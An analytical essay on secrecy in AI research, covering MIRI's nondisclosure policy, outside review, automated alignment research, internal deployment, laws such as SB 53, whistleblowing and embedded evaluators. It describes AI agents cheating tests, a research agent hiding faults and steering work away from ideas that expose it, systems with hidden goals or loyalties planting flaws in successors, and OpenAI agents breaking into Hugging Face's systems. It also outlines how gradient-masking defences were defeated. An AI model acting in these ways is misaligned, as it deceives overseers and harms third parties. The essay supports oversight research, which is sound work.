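A second attempt at secrecy did better. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, led a committee that reviewed fission papers for American journals. Authors agreed to delay publication of work the committee thought sensitive. By then Europe was at war, which made the danger much easier to believe. The arrangement came too late to stop a June 1940 paper on element 93 that pointed the way to plutonium, and British physicists protested its publication.

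In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked for responses to his work on fission and noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet intelligence already had reports of the British work, so Flerov's letter was not the government's only warning.

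Withholding a specific result may have been more effective. Enrico Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many, but they did not publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurements made graphite look unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference publishing the American measurement would have made.

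The later history of the bomb also shows that a gap in capability is a poor measure of how long a method stayed secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium design in June 1945, a month before the United States first tested it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. It spent most of the four years in between building the reactors and factories it needed to use the method.

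AI research shares several of these features. Independent groups reach the same result at about the same time, scientists want credit for being first, and one group can publish what all the others have withheld. Access to compute also limits who can use a method, somewhat as access to plutonium did, though developers can rent compute.

Unlike the bomb project, AI companies sell products that outsiders can study, and their researchers can leave to join competitors. But silence would reveal less today, because frontier developers already withhold most of their training methods for commercial reasons. Someone in Flerov's position who noticed that a company had stopped publishing could not tell whether it had found something dangerous or just something profitable.

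### What a delay of months is worth

If takeoff is fast, a few months of secrecy could cover the whole decisive period. With ten rivals and one leak a year, the simple model gives a 47 percent chance that a secret survives a three-month takeoff and a 22 percent chance that it survives a six-month one. With two rivals and a quarter as many leaks, the chances are 85 and 72 percent. The leading developer would also make more progress in the same four months than it does now. If it doubled its pace, it would make eight months of progress at the old rate before the secret came out. One participant in *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out that outsiders would then see larger jumps between releases, even if progress looked smooth from inside the company.

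The delay would improve safety only if the developer could finish its safety work in time. If that work took three years, the chance of keeping the secret that long would be about 1 in 8,000 in the ten-rival case and 14 percent in the more favourable one. Someone who expects a fast takeoff and also thinks safety work takes years can't rely on secrecy alone. The developer would also have to slow its own progress and hope that no rival found the method in the meantime.

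If progress is gradual, four months is a small part of a process that takes many years. Others eventually learn each method, so a developer has to keep finding and withholding new ones to maintain the same lead. That may be well worth doing commercially, but it reduces danger mainly when there is a particular job to finish before others get the method, such as testing a safeguard or repairing software that the new systems could attack.

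## What secrecy does to safety research

A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time for safety work, and secrecy can slow that work too. MIRI is a useful case because it kept most of its safety research private, predicted the drawbacks of doing so, and later reported how the research had gone.

### What MIRI expected to lose

When Nate Soares explained the nondisclosed-by-default rule in 2018, he listed five drawbacks. MIRI would have a harder time attracting and judging new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their own work. MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and from scientists at other institutions. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support. Keeping research private would also take time and strain relationships.

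Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He was not very worried about depriving outsiders of insights, but he expected MIRI to feel the full effect of the other drawbacks, which had kept it from adopting the rule years earlier. The rule seemed workable in 2018 partly because money had become less of a constraint. MIRI hoped to make up for some of the lost recruitment by meeting people in person. It had taken on 6 interns and 30 summer fellows that year, and it helped run four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. On balance, Soares predicted a "significant net speed-up" in research.

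The gains from secrecy are easier to notice than the costs. Researchers working in secret can feel within hours that they are thinking more freely, but they have no way to notice a criticism that an outsider would have made. An institute that judges secrecy by its own impressions will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit.

### What happened to the research

In December 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress on the research it had begun in 2017, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments.

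Soares offered three possible explanations (poor execution by MIRI, the difficulty of the problem, and flaws in the underlying theory) and did not know which was right. He did not mention secrecy, but it could have contributed to poor execution or a flawed theory, since outsiders might have noticed either one sooner. If the problem was too hard, more feedback would have helped MIRI give up earlier but not succeed.

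The predicted damage to fundraising did not show up in 2020. MIRI received about $6.4 million that year and skipped its usual winter fundraiser. But more than two-thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Large funders can ask for a private briefing before they give, and most small donors can't, so the total is weak evidence of whether secrecy put small donors off.

MIRI also continued to publish some research. In 2020 this included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing how an agent relates to its surroundings, and work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee offered the personal view that the Agent Foundations team, which studies the theory of agents, had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had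 become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also thought that an ambitious research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right choice but had achieved essentially nothing.

The apparent success of MIRI's public work and failure of its private work are hard to compare, because the projects dealt with different problems and the employee judged Agent Foundations partly by its influence on other people, which private research can't have. MIRI may also have kept its riskiest and most ambitious projects private, and those would have failed more often in any case.

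In 2023 MIRI prioritized policy and communication over research because it had concluded that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger, so MIRI began to promote an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. MIRI was pessimistic about the whole field, including groups that published their work. If it was right about them, openness had not been enough to solve the problem either. This is some evidence that the problem was simply hard, but it relies on MIRI's low opinion of other people's research.

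Nobody outside MIRI can settle the question, because nobody knows how the same researchers would have done if they had worked openly, and the 2020 update doesn't give enough technical detail to show where the project went wrong. Jack Clark hoped in 2018 that the policy would at least generate data on its consequences, but it has generated very little, because it also covers most of the research that outsiders would need to see. Others who want to replace gradient descent with something easier to align can learn that MIRI tried and gave up, but not which approaches failed or why.

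### Working under secrecy

Former staff can describe how secrecy affects daily work, though people who write publicly about leaving are probably less satisfied than those who don't. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before MIRI announced its rule. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) also covers the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected organisation that taught reasoning workshops. Taylor writes that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders began to expect human-level AI sooner. It told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to tell an executive about their work instead, and the executive could introduce people with similar projects.

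*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the arrangement that many supporters of secrecy have in mind, in which the best researchers work in one organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside". Its attraction is that they could criticise each other's ideas without spreading them. In Taylor's account, however, MIRI was partly closed on the inside as well, so researchers lost feedback from outsiders and some of the feedback from their colleagues.

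Some readers defended the rule by noting that armies and intelligence agencies also tell staff only what they need to know, which limits the damage if one person leaks. Taylor answered that the rule protected very little, because it concealed only who had a secret project, and that MIRI could have let people admit to having one without saying what it was. This seems right, and Conjecture's 2022 policy allowed exactly that.

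Taylor also writes that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because they thought open discussion could make it arrive sooner. In late 2017 she had a severe mental health crisis in which she believed she could destroy the world, and she thinks this environment contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in reply that the main cause was a separate social circle she belonged to. Taylor responded in a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards*. Personal accounts like these can't establish what caused an illness, and they are better evidence about MIRI's rules than about how those rules affected anyone's health.

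In his reply, Soares wrote that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. He also thought she had misunderstood some conversations, such as those about a plan to use AI to design nanotechnology. He had considered the plan his best concrete idea, but not something MIRI had to do. He neither confirmed nor denied the rule against asking colleagues about their work. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI reported a very different experience, but said this did not make Taylor's account false.

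Thomas Kwa's account is more useful for judging how secrecy affects research, because he connects secrecy to a particular decision. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes his year on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team wanted to understand how an idealised goal-directed system would think. It met Soares for about four hours a day, one week in every six, and usually abandoned a line of research after a few days to a few months.

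Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas about how such systems work, because he considered them too close to insights that would make AI more capable. Team members needed his permission to pass on anything he did tell them, but they could share their own ideas freely. They had trouble telling their own ideas from his, since the project's purpose was to learn to think like him. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from, and this put them off sharing anything.

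Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, an outside safety researcher. He pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. This is the clearest example of the lost feedback that Soares predicted in 2018. It suggests that outside criticism would have saved the team time, but not that the project would have succeeded. Kwa also blames the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

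The argument for withholding Soares's ideas from the team was that the team would probably fail, while sharing them might speed up AI development whether or not it succeeded. One figure suggested for this risk was 15 percent. If success would do as much good as the speed-up would do harm, Soares should have shared his ideas only if that raised the team's chance of success by more than 15 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of beginners. But nobody could measure the risk, and it is hard to tell a 10 percent chance of something like this from a 1 percent chance. If it was 1 percent, sharing would have been worthwhile even if it raised the team's chance of success by just over one point.

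Kwa thinks the team had too little evidence that its ideas were dangerous. He suggests that a team like his could work in public until it starts to produce impressive results and then go private, because it is unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once. Soares argued in 2018 that an insight's dangerous uses may appear only years later. Kwa's rule would not guard against that, but it would spare a team that is stuck the drawbacks of secrecy before it has anything worth hiding.

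Abram Demski, who announced his departure from MIRI in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), still thinks that some research should be private or even highly secretive. But his years there left him with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about doing such research himself.

### How outsiders find errors

Hibbard argued that many readers will find mistakes that a closed team misses. Research on adversarial examples illustrates this well. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered so slightly that people don't notice but an AI system misclassifies it. The attacker usually finds the alteration using the gradient, which shows how much the system's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker.

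In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against such attacks from papers that ICLR had accepted that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Some added a processing step with no usable gradient, and others changed the image at random. The underlying classifier was still easy to fool, but standard attacks could no longer find the images that would fool it.

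Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found ways around this. Where a step had no usable gradient, they ran it normally but used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. Where a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random changes. These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. The original teams had tested their work and reviewers had approved it, but most of the tests used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

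The three researchers also extended the original work by listing signs that a test is misleading. For example, an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, because he can replace it with a different picture. If the attack still fails, the attack is faulty and the defence may be worthless. Other teams can run this check on their own defences with very little effort.

Reviewers cannot test a safeguard properly from published results alone. They need the method, or at least extensive access to the system. If a company announces only that its defence stopped 90 percent of attacks, outsiders cannot design an attack to fit it because they don't know how it works. The company could then go on trusting a defence that a determined attacker would defeat.

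Each additional independent reader adds a chance of finding an error, just as each additional staff member adds a chance of a leak. Suppose each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw and a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the method. Each reviewer is then 20 times as likely to find a flaw as to leak the method.

| Reviewers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leak |
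|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 79% | 7% |
| 50 | 99% | 22% |

The first 15 reviewers provide most of the benefit, and the next 35 mainly add to the risk of a leak. This favours review by a small group over publication if the method is dangerous. Shared assumptions weaken this calculation, as they do with the unilateralist's curse, so having reviewers who think differently from the team matters more than having many of them. With open publication, the team doesn't have to know in advance who will spot the problem.

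A team that replicates an experiment with a different model can discover that a safeguard worked only because of some peculiarity of the original model. Staff at the same company can do this too, but they often use the same models, software and tests, so they may repeat the same mistake.

### Who can take part

Secrecy also limits who can do safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model with a handful of GPUs. Companies now build the most capable models in private and do a growing share of the safety research. Part of the reason is the cost of compute, which publication would not change. But an academic who could afford the experiments would still need to know how the models work and which safety problems their developers have found.

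One possible remedy is a private research space that outsiders can join without taking a job at a company. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* gives reasons this might not achieve much. Academics and doctoral students need to publish, so most of those who joined would be independent researchers. There are few of them, and some are independent because they have less time or skill for research. Each one would also add to the risk of a leak, which might cancel out the value of their work. A consortium of laboratories could run the space instead of a single company, so that members could see research from more than one laboratory.

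A young scientist who spends three years on confidential work has no publications from that time to show the next employer, so the vetted access described earlier suits established researchers better than newcomers. A laboratory could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which results its visitors may publish, such as the faults they find and the tests they develop.

### The hard case of automated alignment research

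The case for publishing safety research is strongest when the work has little other use. It is much weaker for automated alignment research, in which AI agents propose, run and assess experiments aimed at making AI systems do what their developers intend. This is a form of AI R&D automation, and an agent that is good at finding better safety techniques may also be good at finding ways to make models more capable.

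A task that such agents could work on has been available since 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this with existing models, Burns and colleagues let a weak model play the part of the human supervisor. They trained a stronger model on the weak model's answers, many of which were wrong, and compared it with a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

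$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak supervisor} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right, the strong model gets 75 percent after learning from it, and a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80 percent. The strong model has then recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75. In the experiments, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its supervisor was only about as good as GPT-2. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to the judgments that human supervisors make.

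A computer can calculate this score without human help, so an agent could improve it with a loop like Karpathy's autoresearch. Suppose a safety team does this and its agents find a technique that raises the score from 0.50 to 0.80. The team then has to decide what to publish.

| What the team could publish | Use for safety | Use for making AI more capable |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions and scoring program | Others can check the result and compare techniques | Little |
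| The number of ideas tried, with all their scores | Others can tell a real gain from a lucky one and avoid dead ends | Little |
| The ways in which agents cheated | Others can repair their own tests | Some, since every automated research loop needs tests that agents can't cheat |
| The technique the agents found | Others can try it on different models and look for faults | Some, since learning from faulty answers makes cheap training data more useful |
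| The agents' code, instructions and division of work | Others can automate their own safety research | A great deal, since a user can replace the safety score with a capability score |

An outsider who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of the gain is luck, because that depends partly on how many ideas the agents tried. If they try 1,000 useless ideas and random noise shifts each score by a typical 0.02, the best of them will look about 0.065 better than the starting point. The team can publish the number of attempts and test the winner on fresh questions without revealing anything about how its agents work.

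Outsiders can also check the winning technique without the agents that found it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. The team could therefore withhold the design of its agents and still let others look for errors in the technique. But then only the team could produce new techniques at the same rate, and safety researchers at universities would fall further behind.

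How much the team would achieve by withholding its design depends on what is already public. If the design is no better than the working research loops that Karpathy and Weco have published, keeping it secret protects almost nothing and deprives other safety researchers of a useful tool. If it is much better, a careless reader could gain a lot by replacing a single score, so the team has good reason to withhold it.

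The agents' logs are the hardest item to classify. An untrustworthy agent could report a technique that passes every test but has a fault the tests don't cover. It could also steer the research away from ideas that would expose its own behaviour, and examining the winning technique would not reveal those ideas. To rule this out, reviewers need to see what the agents tried, what they ignored and how they explained their choices. Logs this detailed would also reveal much of the design, so the team would have to either leave the agents' honesty unchecked or show the logs to a few reviewers it trusts.

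## Can a secret programme be held to account?

A company can show its research agents' logs to a few reviewers it trusts, but it still decides whether to have reviewers and what they may tell others. If it uses AI to improve AI in private, outsiders may not know that the work is under way. They can't check what the company says about safety, and they may not realise how powerful the company has become until no one can restrain it.

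### What could go unnoticed

When a company sells an AI system, customers find its faults and complain about them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often respond to such public scrutiny with improvements, and that internal deployment provides no similar signal.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, describes two ways a secret programme could end badly. In the first, a company automates its research with a system that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system plants flaws in its successors, and they go undetected because nobody is looking for them. In the second, the system does what the company wants, and the company pulls so far ahead that it gains enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions.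 Governments don't notice in time to prepare.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, thinks secrecy would make both outcomes more likely. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that the public usually hears of a new capability three to nine months after it exists. He expects this delay to grow as AI takes over research, because fewer people will need to know. A few dozen staff might then have to work out whether a system better than any human expert can be trusted, and an even smaller group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. That group would have strong incentives to believe it hadn't taken huge risks.

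Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AI company, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

He used to think that openness would make the competition more reckless. He now thinks competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is good for foreign states with large spy agencies but weaker for rival companies, which can't spy on that scale and might speed up if they knew exactly what was working.

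*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Seizing a country by force has always required soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, but AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. The report describes leaders who replace staff with AI that obeys only them, developers who give a system a hidden loyalty that later systems inherit, and small groups with exclusive access to the best systems. Its remedies include rules against using AI for a coup, inspections for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems so that no one person controls them.

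None of this has happened, so the case rests on what secrecy would make possible. People close to the work take that possibility seriously. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field et al., 2026) lists concentrated power among the concerns its 25 participants raised most often, and six of them expected the winner to take everything. But sixteen expressed some scepticism that each improvement would speed up the next, and without that feedback a lasting, hidden lead is much less likely.

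### Who should be told

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies treat internal use almost as strictly as a public release. A company would test a system for scheming before its own staff could use it. A written policy would set out which employees and which other AI systems could use the system, and for what. An oversight board would have usage records and could make the final decision on whether to deploy the system internally. The company might also limit how much critical code the system could write without human help.

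Stix and colleagues want this board to inform staff who use the system and, where national security is at stake, a government agency. The agency would see test results, usage policies and emergency plans, and might be able to veto some decisions. Outside experts could test the system on the company's premises under nondisclosure agreements. Stix and colleagues also suggest resident inspectors, like those at nuclear power stations. They hope companies would accept these measures in exchange for government help with security and energy.

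Telling an agency about a secret programme may not be enough, because disclosure limited to a few officials could add powerful members to the secret group. In his essay, Kokotajlo predicts that a company's leaders would bring in the White House even if they meant to abuse their power. A president who hears about the project only from a whistleblower may shut it down, but if the company has already told him that the technology is vital and must stay out of Chinese hands, he will probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

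His own remedy is to inform the public while keeping the weights from terrorists. He wants company leaders to promise that they will not train such a system in secret. Once their models reach agreed scores on standard tests, they would post the results of their best internal systems. They would publish their case for believing the systems are safe, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.

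If ten thousand people knew a training method and each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it, a leak would be practically certain. But Kokotajlo's researchers would send questions to a model and study its answers, which would reveal much less than reading the code that trained it. The main risk is that a competitor would train its own model on the answers. Monitoring would catch large-scale copying more easily than a small amount of copying spread over many accounts.

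He admits that his plan would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but thinks this is worth it because 10 to 1,000 times as many people would be looking for faults. The same small group would still make the decisions, however, and nobody outside the company could overrule them.

### Does accountability require the method?

Defenders of secrecy can answer that the public needs to know what a company is doing and how carefully, but doesn't need to know its detailed methods. Whether this is right depends on what outsiders are trying to find out.

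| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Does it reveal the method? |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | Shares of work, numbers of agents, results over time | Hardly |
| Who can give the most capable system orders? | Access lists and usage logs | Hardly |
| Has the company kept its safety promises? | Incident records, internal messages, interviews with staff | A little |
| Is progress about to speed up again? | What is causing the current speed-up | A good deal |
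| Would the safeguards stop a system that tried to get round them? | The design of the safeguards, and attacks adapted to it | A good deal |
| Does the system have a hidden goal or loyalty? | Training data, training code and access to the weights | Nearly all of it |

The answer works well for the first three questions, which include most of what voters and legislators would want to know about a company's power. It fails for the last question, because a secret loyalty would not show up in any published figures.

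Companies and evaluators have already faced this problem. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with earlier negotiations as saying that the information companies guard most closely can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. METR's November study of Anthropic shows one way to handle this. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, estimates of its models' progress and interviews with researchers, then redacted much of this from the published version.

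Inspectors need access to at least some of the method, but the people who read their reports usually don't. The public therefore has to trust the inspectors, and that trust depends on who chose them, who pays them and whether they can say publicly when a company refuses a request.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

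The public sees the framework but not the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. A company may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible way to keep a method private, because readers at least know that something is missing.

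The law's definition of catastrophe is narrower than the fears described above. It covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve specified conduct by a model, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company could gradually become dominant through secret self-improvement without any such incident, and SB 53 would not require it to assess that danger.

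New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, while California normally allows 15 days. According to Lawfare, both states spare smaller companies by tying their rules to annual revenue of $500 million or more. That threshold makes sense for companies that sell their models, but a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses its models only for research could fall below it.

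The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models might never require a report on a model that stays off the market. Developers who sign the code promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before they place the model on the market. They also promise to publish a summary where this is necessary to deal with the risks, though they may leave out sensitive commercial information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that, more generally, most regulatory duties begin at external release.

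Stix and colleagues are more hopeful. They examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" could cover more than a commercial release in most of them. A few definitions expressly include internal use. But a broad reading protects nobody until a regulator or court adopts it, and regulators can't easily apply the law to a system they don't know about.

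Companies can also comply with a law in form only. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions. He doesn't know how a law could specify risk reports that would be hard for any leading company to game.

Anthropic had supported the California and New York laws and a similar transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such measures were no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for compulsory outside testing, with automated AI research as one of the four risks to test for, and for a government agency that could block a dangerous model. He compared this to inspecting aircraft before they fly. But a developer can use an internal research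 system without ever releasing it, so the agency would need the power to inspect the system without waiting for an application to release it.

### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic's regular figures on how much research Claude leads reveal very little of its method. In November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, the perplexity of its models over time, which thezvi, in *AI #196*, describes as a proposed way of measuring the industry's pace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability $p_i$ at each of $N$ positions, its perplexity is

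$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Outsiders who see perplexity falling faster can tell that pretraining is speeding up, but not whether the cause is a better algorithm, more hardware or better data.

The measure can also miss rapid progress made in later training, in which a model practises on problems. Much of what makes a model useful for research comes from this training, which may barely change its perplexity. Scores are comparable only if companies use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way. A company that wanted to look slow could also leave out its best internal model.

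Amodei has admitted the general weakness of self-reporting. Although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, he said, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Severin Field's proposals would leave companies less choice about what to disclose. He wants Congress to question company leaders and senior researchers under oath about recursive self-improvement, and a federal agency to measure for itself the length of the research tasks AI can complete. The agency would also hold regular, anonymised interviews with researchers at the leading companies, so that the government could compare what staff expect with what their employers announce.

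Visibility of this kind has wide support. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures, but in the body of the paper they report only five who clearly preferred these measures to fixed limits.

### Staff who speak out

A company's employees are the people most likely to know if it is hiding something. But the rules that prevent leaks also make warnings less likely. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 300 people know, the chance of at least one report is about 95 percent. If only 30 know, in line with the few dozen Kokotajlo expects, it falls to 26 percent.

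Fear of punishment also makes exposure less likely. If it cuts each person's chance of reporting the project from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance that at least one of the 300 does so falls from 95 to 45 percent.

Until 2024, OpenAI gave its staff a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

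OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms, including papers with Altman's signature. OpenAI promised not to cancel the equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

Ordinary confidentiality terms already covered technical secrets, so this secrecy did nothing to keep a dangerous method from careless people. The extra promise mainly suppressed opinions and complaints. Hiding it made things worse, because outsiders who noticed that former employees rarely criticised the company could have taken their silence as a good sign, when some had a large financial reason to stay quiet.

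Under SB 53, a developer may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious catastrophic danger or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

That omission became important in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Without knowing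 what the three shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a legitimate secret. But either way, the firings could discourage employees from cooperating with evaluators, since they can't always tell in advance which facts count as sensitive.

### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to a technical report OpenAI released in August, the company concluded four days after the disclosure that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The public therefore first heard about it from the victim. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, nobody outside the company would have had anything to disclose.

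OpenAI did let outsiders investigate. Two people from METR and one from another safety nonprofit got two days on site and then two further visits, six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's August report counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To read them all in six eight-hour days, the three investigators together would have had to get through about eight a minute.

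They relied heavily on AI agents to do the analysis instead. They warned in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details, and were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. So the investigators could have missed something even in records that OpenAI willingly handed over. Evaluators need enough time and staff to examine the records, as well as access to them.

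They were also investigating only one event. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested the claim yet. If it is even roughly right, an outside report on the most famous case gave little indication of how often such incidents happened.

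### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, they would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and study models' behaviour during training. Anthropic promised to adopt the arrangement whatever its competitors did, and Altman said OpenAI would too. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

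Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would test Anthropic's models. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

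METR is a better candidate. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. By 15 October, six METR employees had offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

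The largest exception is model architecture, which Anthropic withholds along with customer data and legally privileged information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or decide which of its accounts they see.

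OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators. Their terms are much narrower than those in Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
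| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that stay internal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

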